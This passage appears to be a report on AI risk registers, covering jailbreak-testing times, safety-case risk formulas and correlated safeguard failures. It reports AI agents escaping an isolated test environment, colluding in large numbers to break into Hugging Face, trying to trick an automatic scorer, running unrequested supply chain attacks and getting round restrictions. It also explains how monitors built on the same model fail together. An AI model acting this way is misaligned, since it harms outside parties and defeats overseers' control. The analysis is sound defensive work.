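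The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and the improvements apply only to some kinds of harmful request.

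A safeguard that takes several hours to break delays an attacker more if the provider repairs weaknesses quickly. Suppose an attacker works nine hours a day for 90 days and needs six hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak keeps working, the attacker loses less than 1% of the available time. If the provider repairs the weakness every day, the attacker has to find a new jailbreak each day and has only three hours left for the harmful project. The entry should therefore record the repair time next to the testers' time. Both figures can go out of date. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a figure based on human testers may overstate the time attackers now need.

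Some safeguards are applied before a model is released. In October 2026, AISI assessed one of these, the filtering of dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. It found the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The risk entry for such a model needs an indicator of how much fine-tuning restores the dangerous capability, because the provider can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

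### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to relate the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

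Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer each one, and the developer records every hour how many requests each tester has gotten answered so far. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The testers should be at least as skilled and well resourced as the novices, and they should have no stake in the company that might discourage them from finding failures.

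Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because banned testers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers are not banned but receive a time penalty whenever they would have been. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the length of the penalty.

The developer then turns hours into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. The yearly risk is

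*R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times people invest)*.

The developer calculates this once with the safeguarded model and once with no model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. (The paper's formula for the second case uses the success curve of the unprotected model, which must be a slip, because that model would then add no risk.)

The red-team results enter through the success curve. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs extra time *E(r)* to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

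*p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)*.

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some people give up before then.

In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, of which 12 last 30 days, six last 90 days and two last 180 days. Without a model, each 60 days of work adds 1 percentage point to an attempt's chance of success. With an unprotected model, 15 days of work adds the same amount. The expected number of successes is 0.21 a year without the model and 0.84 with it, an increase of 0.63. If safeguards make attackers lose two days for every productive day, as in the daily-repair example, only a third of their time is productive. The expected number then falls to 0.28, so the model adds 0.07. A developer that tolerates up to 0.1 added successes a year may release the model with these safeguards.

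Testing continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the risk estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer commits to correcting the deployment within one month. Clymer and colleagues tested this period by simulating a sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. They say the one-month period is arbitrary and that their approach would probably not work for harms that take only a few days. A single cyberattack may be one such harm.

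They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They write that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. Like the method of Murray and colleagues, the calculation keeps the number of attempts fixed, no matter how much easier the assistant makes it to succeed.

### Tests with safeguards switched off

The safety case needs a success curve for the unprotected model, and testers can obtain evidence for it only by removing the safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some filters disabled, to find out what models can do. If a harmful event occurs in a share *u* of runs without a safeguard and a share *r* with it, the safeguard stops

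*c = 1 − r/u*

of these events. The first rate belongs in the inherent risk field of an entry and the second in the residual risk field.

In September 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra still occasionally carried one out after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems.

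The result measures what the model tends to do, so it belongs in an entry on loss of control and is only weak evidence about criminals who misuse the model. It also can't fill in the residual field, because the test provides no rate with the classifiers on. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. To bring the rate down to 1% of runs, the safeguards would have to stop 96.6% of the attacks by Astra and 84.1% of those by Sol. A provider could replay the same scenarios with the classifiers on and record the share of attacks stopped next to the required share.

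AISI's main caveat is that the models may have noticed that they were in a simulation. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites an AISI finding of up to 12% of runs when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. Because the set-up also matters, an entry that quotes 29.2% or 12% needs to include the instructions the model had.

OpenAI's own test without production safeguards ranked the two models in the opposite order. It used the hardest tasks from a cyber benchmark to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had modelled the test on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had strengthened Astra's training on security restrictions. Astra may have improved on situations like that incident without becoming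 safer in the ones AISI simulated. AISI's 29.2% result is a reason not to assume that Astra's zero in this scenario would hold in others.

Capability tests without safeguards have produced even higher rates. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. Stricter safeguards are a reason to expect a lower residual risk, but OpenAI would need a test of them to say how much lower.

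### Why both errors make residual risk look smaller

A capability test can miss an ability, and a safeguard test can miss a weakness. In the earlier notation, missed ability makes the testers' estimate of capability, *k′*, at most *k*, and missed weaknesses make their estimate of safeguard strength, *c′*, at least *c*. It follows that

*R(k′, c′) ≤ R(k, c)*.

Both errors push the estimate down, so they cannot cancel out. The table shows how they combine in the invented safety case. Missed ability means that the model speeds up attackers 1.5 times as much as the tests showed, and missed weaknesses mean that attackers lose one day per productive day instead of two.

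| Case | Added successes a year |
|---|---|
| As tested | 0.07 |
| Missed weaknesses only | 0.21 |
| Missed ability only | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.42 |
| Both, but with 4 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.08 |

Each error alone triples the added risk, and both together multiply it by six. The provider would have released the model at a risk of 0.07, below the tolerance of 0.1.

Both errors are likely in practice. AISI acknowledges in its trends report that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities. After Zero Energy, it wrote that the models' real capabilities probably exceed the published results. On safeguards, Google DeepMind calls it "naive" to conclude from its own failure to cause harm that outsiders would also fail, since an attacker may put in much more effort.

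The errors may also be linked. Clymer and colleagues' graders compare each answer with the unprotected model's answer. If the developer has not brought out that model's full ability, the top of the scale is too low. A safeguarded answer can then score 1 and still be less useful than what a better-equipped attacker would get.

A provider can compensate by being cautious elsewhere in the estimate. In the last row of the table, the provider assumed 20 attempts a year and there are really four, so the model adds 0.08 successes even with both errors, and the decision to release was right. A provider can also build caution into the tests themselves. Google DeepMind makes the system easier to attack by giving its red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards' thresholds. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent than the novices they stand in for.

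Test conditions can also be easier for attackers than real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several examples from Zero Energy. The network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A provider that took the 12 successes as the success rate against real companies would probably overstate the risk.

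The reply is sound, because the inequality holds only when everything else in the estimate is right. But it doesn't justify assuming that the errors cancel. In the table, the caution has to cover a sixfold error, and a provider can't know how large an error it has to cover. The margin of caution may also shrink. If easier attacks raise the number of attempts from four to eight, the added risk doubles to 0.17, even though the tests and safeguards stay the same. Adding more caution has drawbacks too. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

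A provider that relies on this reply should name the cautious input in the entry and state how large an error it would cover. In the invented case, the entry could read: "We assume 20 attempts a year, though we expect four. This would cover an error of up to a factor of seven in the added risk. Reopen the entry if there are signs of more than four attempts a year." Those signs have to come from outside the test, for example from account bans, police reports or discussions in criminal forums.

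## Studies of safeguards that serve many risks and fail together

Providers rarely rely on one safeguard. Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for a series of safeguards against the same harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the Swiss cheese model to AI. In this model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

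If *n* layers each miss a share *q* of harmful requests and fail independently, a share *qⁿ* gets past all of them. Three layers that each miss 10% would then let through 0.1³ = 0.1%. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. If the ten always failed together, they would fail 10% of the time, the same as one technique alone.

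Reliability engineers handle cases between these extremes with the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several layers. The factor *β* is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the other layers. Each layer then misses a share *βq* for the common reason and (1 − *β*)*q* for reasons of its own. A harmful request gets through if the common cause occurs or if every layer happens to fail separately:

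*P ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ*.

With *q* = 10%, *β* = 10% and three layers, this gives 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107. About 1.1% of harmful requests get through, some ten times more than under independence. The common cause accounts for 1 percentage point of this, so similar extra layers barely help:

| Change to the three layers | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07% |
| Add a fourth layer of the same kind | 1.01% |
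| Halve the common cause, so that *β* = 5% | 0.59% |
| Add a layer that misses half of all requests but shares no cause with the others | 0.54% |
| Halve every layer's miss rate to 5% | 0.51% |

Adding a weak safeguard whose failures are unrelated to those of the existing ones halves what gets through, while adding a strong safeguard of the same kind as the existing ones reduces it by about a twentieth. Dung and Mai reach the same conclusion about research, and would often prioritize a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with others.

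The 10% for *β* is an assumption, but a provider can estimate its own value by sending the same harmful requests through each layer separately, even when another layer has already blocked them, and counting the requests that all of them miss. In 1,000 requests, three independent layers that each miss 10% would jointly miss about one, and layers with *β* = 10% would miss about 11. The formula also assumes that the common cause defeats every layer, so a weakness that affects only two of the three needs its own term.

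### When a layer counts as independent

Engineers in the chemical industry must show that a protection layer is independent before they credit it with reducing a risk. Under layer of protection analysis, a method associated with the process-safety standard IEC 61511, the layer must meet four conditions. It must be designed to stop the particular hazard. It must work whatever started the accident and whether or not the other layers have failed. Its reliability must be known and sufficient, usually no more than one failure in ten demands. People must also be able to test and audit it. Two alarms that read the same sensor normally count as only one layer.

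Many AI safeguards would fail the independence condition. If a provider bans accounts when its output classifier flags them, an attacker who gets past the classifier also avoids the ban, so the two count as one layer. Checking customers' identity before giving them access to sensitive tools would count separately, because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

According to Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the software standard IEEE 1012 treats reviewers as independent if they are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough, because two separate organisations can license the same model or fine-tune copies of it and then miss the same problems. A register should therefore record what each safeguard is built from, including its base model, training data and supporting software, as well as who runs it.

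### Separately written programs

The best-known test of independence, from 1986, concerns N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer counts. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random ones.

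Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 (including those six) succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' understanding. For example, more than one programmer checked only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The common failures involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers had not prevented them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They cautioned that the result came from one small program and might not apply to others.

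In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures came from the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Using different agents did not remove the overlap. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both had failed at least once, 87 had failed on exactly the same tests.

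Using different models seems to reduce shared failures more than other kinds of variety do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the language or prompt helped much less than changing the model. Manual inspection also showed that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault, so a provider cannot assume that two safeguards are unrelated just because they fail on different tests.

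Both 2026 studies are preprints about code, and neither tests safeguards. They are still relevant because a model's safeguards often consist of other models.

Testing cannot confirm that safeguards fail independently when the claimed failure rate is very low, a problem Butler and Finelli describe in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If a provider multiplies its layers' miss rates and gets one in a million, it would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure to check that rate directly, by the rule of three.

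### When one model monitors another

Layers can fail together even if they have no component in common, because some situations are hard for every layer. Ghanem gives a formula for this in software, which also suits a model that monitors another model. Let *b(x)* be the chance that the acting model does something harmful in situation *x*, and *t(x)* the chance that the monitor misses it. The rate of undetected harm is

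*E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)*,

where *E* is the average over situations and the covariance *Cov* is positive when the two chances tend to be high in the same situations. Suppose that in half of all situations both chances are 2%, and in the other half both are 18%. Each averages 10%, so a provider that multiplies the averages expects 1% undetected harm. The actual rate is (0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 1.64%.

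The failures of a monitor and the system it watches can have a larger covariance when both are built from the same model, because an action that seems normal to one may seem normal to the other. Testers can check for this by comparing the monitor's miss rate on violations they planted with its miss rate on violations the model produced itself. If the monitor misses 10% of the planted violations and 30% of the model's own, the ratio is 3, and undetected harm is three times as common as the provider would estimate by multiplying the violation rate by the 10% miss rate. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The comparison is fair only if the planted violations are of the same general kind as the model's own.

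Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. If the trend towards similar errors continues, a provider that upgrades its model and monitor together may weaken the monitoring even if both score better on their own tests. In 2026, Yang found that stacked model safeguards miss the same harmful actions more often than they would if their errors were independent.

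One remedy is a safeguard that doesn't learn from data, such as a program that blocks connections to any server not on a list. It doesn't share a model's learned blind spots, but it covers only what its designers anticipated. Ghanem recommends such tools wherever they exist. People can also provide an independent check, but a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may adopt it, so reviewers should judge the case before seeing the verdict.

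### Training techniques with the same weaknesses

Safeguards against loss of control include training techniques that are meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Dung and Mai compared seven of them:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses ratings from another model, which applies written rules.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
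- In debate, two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

For each technique, they asked which of seven conditions could make it fail. The table gives the answers from their summary table.

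| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of the technique | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
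| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

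AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback could fail under five of them. All three need few enough resources to be used today, but combining them gives a provider little more protection against these conditions than using one alone.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that threatens both is the last one. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general model trained with debate, so this pair is a research proposal that a provider could not yet cite as a safeguard. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table apart from their cost, which competing companies have little reason to pay.

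Dung and Mai base their analysis on argument rather than experiment and call it highly exploratory. Their text also contradicts their table in places. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They also treat extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text but leave this open in the table.

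Two techniques that share five very unlikely conditions may fail together less often than two that share one likely condition, so the number of shared conditions also doesn't measure correlation. A provider therefore can't derive a beta factor from the table, but can check each safeguard in a loss-of-control entry against its rows. Dung and Mai left monitoring and evaluation out of their comparison, and they consider such measures promising because these work so differently from training.

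### Shared safeguards in a risk register

A provider can find its shared safeguards, those that several risk entries cite, by making a table of all its safeguards and entries. In the invented register below, each percentage is the share of harm that gets past a safeguard, measured only on cases that the safeguards above it missed. Multiplying these percentages therefore does not assume that the safeguards fail independently.

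| Safeguard | Biological agent | Network attacks | Fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (shared) | 40% | 20% | 50% | – |
| Output classifier (shared, built on model M) | 10% | 10% | 50% | – |
| Identity checks for biology tools | 50% | – | – | – |
| Limit on bulk messages | – | – | 10% | – |
| Monitor of the agent's actions (built on model M) | – | – | – | 10% |
| Isolated computing environment | – | – | – | 20% |
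| Added incidents a year without safeguards | 0.6 | 4 | 200 | 2 |
| Residual risk (added incidents a year) | 0.012 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Tolerance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.05 |

For network attacks, the residual risk is 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 added incidents a year. All four entries are within tolerance. The classifier and the action monitor, which appear to be separate safeguards for separate risks, are both fine-tuned copies of model M, a smaller model the provider also owns.

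The removal test assumes that a shared safeguard or component has stopped working and recalculates every entry without it:

| What fails | Biological agent | Network attacks | Fraud | Loss of control | Entries that reopen | Entries over tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.03 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 | Biological agent, network attacks, fraud | Network attacks |
| Output classifier | 0.12 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.04 | Biological agent, network attacks, fraud | Biological agent, network attacks |
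| Both, through one jailbreak | 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 0.04 | Biological agent, network attacks, fraud | All three |
| Model M | 0.12 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | All four | All except fraud |

Every entry that cites the failed safeguard reopens, even if its new residual risk is within tolerance, because the recorded figure is no longer correct. When model M fails, the loss-of-control entry reopens too. A provider that searched its register only for the word "classifier" would miss that entry, so the register needs to record each safeguard's components as well as its name.

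The test keeps the remaining percentages fixed, which is usually cautious. Without refusal training, the classifier would also receive the easy requests that training used to stop, and it would probably catch a larger share of those. But if the same attack has also weakened the classifier, the fixed percentages are too optimistic. The row for a joint failure covers that case.

The entries' residual risks are not independent, for the same reason that layers of safeguards are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one jailbreak defeats both refusal training and the classifier and the provider cannot repair them that year. There would then be a 10% chance each year that the biological, network and fraud entries all exceed their tolerances. A provider that treated these as three independent 10% events would calculate that chance as 0.1%.

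This correlation affects the chance of a very bad year but not the expected total harm, since averages add up the same way with or without it. If the provider's overall tolerance limits that chance, the provider cannot simply check each entry by itself.

Each entry's figure should also account for the possible failure. For network attacks, the expected number of added incidents is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.47 a year, almost five times the tolerance, although the entry lists 0.08. The biological entry rises from 0.012 to 0.041 and stays within its tolerance of 0.05. If the provider had recorded only the residual risk when everything works, it would have missed the problem with network attacks.

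Sharing safeguards also has benefits. One repair restores every affected entry, and the provider can test each safeguard more thoroughly when there are fewer of them. In the example, network attacks are the worst case because that entry has only shared safeguards. Adding even a modest separate safeguard would help there more than in the fraud entry, where the message limit already contains most of the damage.

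### Why layers help even when they fail together

Several correlated layers are still much better than one. In the opening example, three layers with a common cause of failure let through 1.07% of harmful requests, whereas one layer lets through 10%. Knight and Leveson concluded from their experiment that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they suggested using more versions to compensate.

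Ron and colleagues measured the benefit of majority voting by testing all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million tests and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures. Voting removed two thirds of the failures, but a provider that assumed independence would have overstated the benefit several hundredfold.

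These figures do not transfer directly to safeguards, because a vote fails when two of three programs fail, whereas a request usually gets past safeguards only if every layer misses it. The researchers also used random tests, while an attacker searches for inputs that get past every layer. If 1.07% of independent attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 66% chance of at least one success. With independent layers the chance would be about 10%, and with a single layer success would be almost certain. Layers therefore slow down a persistent attacker even if they share a weakness, which gives the provider more time to notice the attempts.

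Each extra layer also blocks some harmless requests. Three layers that each block 0.5% of them will together block up to 1.5% if they block different requests, but only 0.5% if they always block the same ones. Layers with little in common may therefore block more harmless requests as well as more attacks. A provider that can accept only a limited number of false blocks should choose layers whose failures have different causes.

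## Incident reports and monitoring of released models

A residual risk level remains an estimate until an incident occurs in the real world. An incident proves that a harm can happen outside a test, but estimating its rate also requires knowing the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws described earlier. The models ran as agents in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got past these controls on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Although nobody had told them to attack the company, they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

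OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

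The two reports give different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The difference matters for the entry's action plan because a provider that accepts OpenAI's explanation might only hide the answers better, which would not stop agents that want to study the scorer.

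OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions and the second, reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products. The remaining safeguards were the isolated environment, network controls and security monitoring.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original rate. These safeguards would stop more than 99% of such attacks, by the formula used earlier, *c = 1 − r/u*. This is useful evidence for an entry on customers' agents, but it can't lower the residual risk of the evaluations themselves, which ran without these safeguards.

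OpenAI had several near misses. In late May, a team there noticed agents with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how extensively the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Near misses are grounds for reassessment under the EU Code, and a risk entry on escapes from evaluations would have had three before the attack.

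Afterwards, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. It restricted network access and added a second, separate layer of network isolation. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding work, to training and evaluations. Staff now receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A register could use this 30-minute limit as a key control indicator.

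OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had studied the incident to improve its monitors, so a replay of it is weak evidence that they would catch the next one, which may look different.

### The earlier assessment of the same risk

OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, on 9 July, after agents had reached the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol's cyber capability High but not Critical. In tests, Sol could find software flaws and build parts of an attack, but it could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own. In August, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown agents working together to "successfully attack hardened production environments".

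These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the main attacker was an unreleased research model of similar scale to Sol, hundreds of agents pooled their findings, and some had far more reasoning effort than customers can use. Sol agents played a smaller part, although they repeated one of the exploits and copied some private data. The incident therefore does not refute the rating, and OpenAI again rated Sol High when it released a new version in August. But the incident shows that a provider can't infer what many agents can do together from what one agent does in a test. When it previewed Sol, OpenAI had warned that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

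The system card was more accurate about behaviour. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' wishes more often than GPT-5.5, mainly because it was more persistent, but that the absolute rates were low. AISI had seen Sol try to cheat in 12% of its cyber test samples. METR had also detected attempts to cheat, but its June tests focused on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment. The evidence for a loss-of-control entry was therefore available before the incident, but someone reading only the cyber rating would have missed it.

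### Why one incident gives no rate

As with repeated prompts, a low rate per run can still lead to an incident. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so at least one escape attempt was likely even if only one run in 10,000 ended in one.

The 700 attackers are better treated as one event because the agents influenced each other. One agent set up the main channel for messages, more than 50 others joined within hours, and many of the later attackers might have done nothing without them. If there were between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, dividing 700 by that number gives a rate between 0.8% and 3.5%, but this treats the attackers as independent.

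The rate is then best measured per whole evaluation campaign, but OpenAI has not published how many comparable campaigns it ran. If the incident was the only one in 50 campaigns, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.05% to 10.6% per campaign. If it was the only one in 500, the upper bound is 1.1%. A risk entry that cites the incident without the number of campaigns should leave the rate blank.

A rate from this incident would not apply to evaluations with solvable tasks. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. This group accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so a task in it was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A provider can lower the risk by removing broken tasks or by giving agents a way to report that a task seems impossible.

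### Evaluations that cause harm

Tests with the safeguards switched off also expose the outside world to an unprotected model, and better elicitation can increase the danger. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages. Large budgets make a capability score more trustworthy, but they therefore also require stronger containment. A register needs an entry for harm caused by the provider's own testing, including tests of research models that the provider never intends to release.

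Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI, disclosed breaches during cyber evaluations. The Meta and Google cases involved the same testing contractor. Tests by outside evaluators can also come close to a breach without causing one. OpenAI reports in the system card that Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert during an impossible task at AISI.

When several companies use the same contractor, one error by that contractor can affect all of their risk registers. If one faulty test environment led to both breaches, they are weak evidence that Meta's and Google's models share a dangerous tendency, and much stronger evidence of a problem with the contractor. Someone who counts them as two independent incidents will overestimate the evidence for a shared tendency and may overlook the contractor's problem. Because two breaches can involve the same contractor and still have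 different causes, each report should state the cause.

The contractor's other customers should check the environment and the scores it produced, even if they have had no incident themselves. A model with an unplanned route to the internet may have looked up answers, which would make its score too high. A provider that names the contractor next to each result can find every affected entry, just as it would after a shared safeguard failed.

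### Monitoring of released models

Routine monitoring can supply the denominator that incident reports lack, because providers can estimate rates of misuse from samples of traffic. Providers publish some case reports about accounts they have banned, but these don't show how many users behaved well or how much misuse the provider missed.

For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write the last reply again, and used automatic labels to count replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the estimates with that model's real traffic. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

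The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excludes conversations with images or other media. OpenAI adds that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also could not fairly check the forecast it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. A provider that wants to test its forecasts has to keep the old method running alongside the new one.

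These gaps can change a count considerably. Let *n* be the number of confirmed cases of misuse, *v* the share of traffic the provider analyses and *h* the share of misuse its monitor catches there. If the rest of the traffic is similar, the true number is about

*n / (v × h)*.

OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Suppose a provider with such a monitor analyses 60% of its traffic and confirms 500 cases. The formula gives a total of about 1,030. If misuse is three times as common among users who opted out, the total is about 1,860. Criminals have a reason to opt out, so the provider should not assume that misuse is equally common in both groups.

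Monitoring data can then revise the number of attempts in a risk model. Treat the existing estimate as if it came from *a* attempts seen over *b* years, and add *n* attempts observed over *t* years. The new estimate is

*(a + n) / (b + t)*.

In the invented safety case from an earlier section, the provider expected four attempts a year. If it gives that estimate the weight of one year of observation and then finds nine attempts in six months, the new estimate is 13 / 1.5, or about 8.7 a year. That section showed that about twice the expected number of attempts would push the added risk over the tolerance if the tests had missed both ability and weaknesses. The weight *b* is a judgement, and the entry should state it, because with a weight of ten years the estimate would rise only to 4.7.

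Monitoring also reveals failures that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that circumvented restrictions during limited internal use, in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and replayed some of the situations with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. A risk entry can cite such a replay as a direct test of its safeguards, but only for failures that have already happened.

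### What an absence of reports is worth

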